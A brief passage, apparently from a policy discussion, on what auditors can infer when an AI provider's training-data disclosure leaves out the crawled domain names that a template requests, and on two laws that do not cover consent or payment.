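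The duty also changes what an auditor can infer from some gaps. If a provider leaves out the domain names that the template requests, the auditor can rule out the possibility that nobody asked for them, but still can't tell which sites the provider crawled. Neither law covers consent or pay, so a missing statement about either is as hard to interpret as before.
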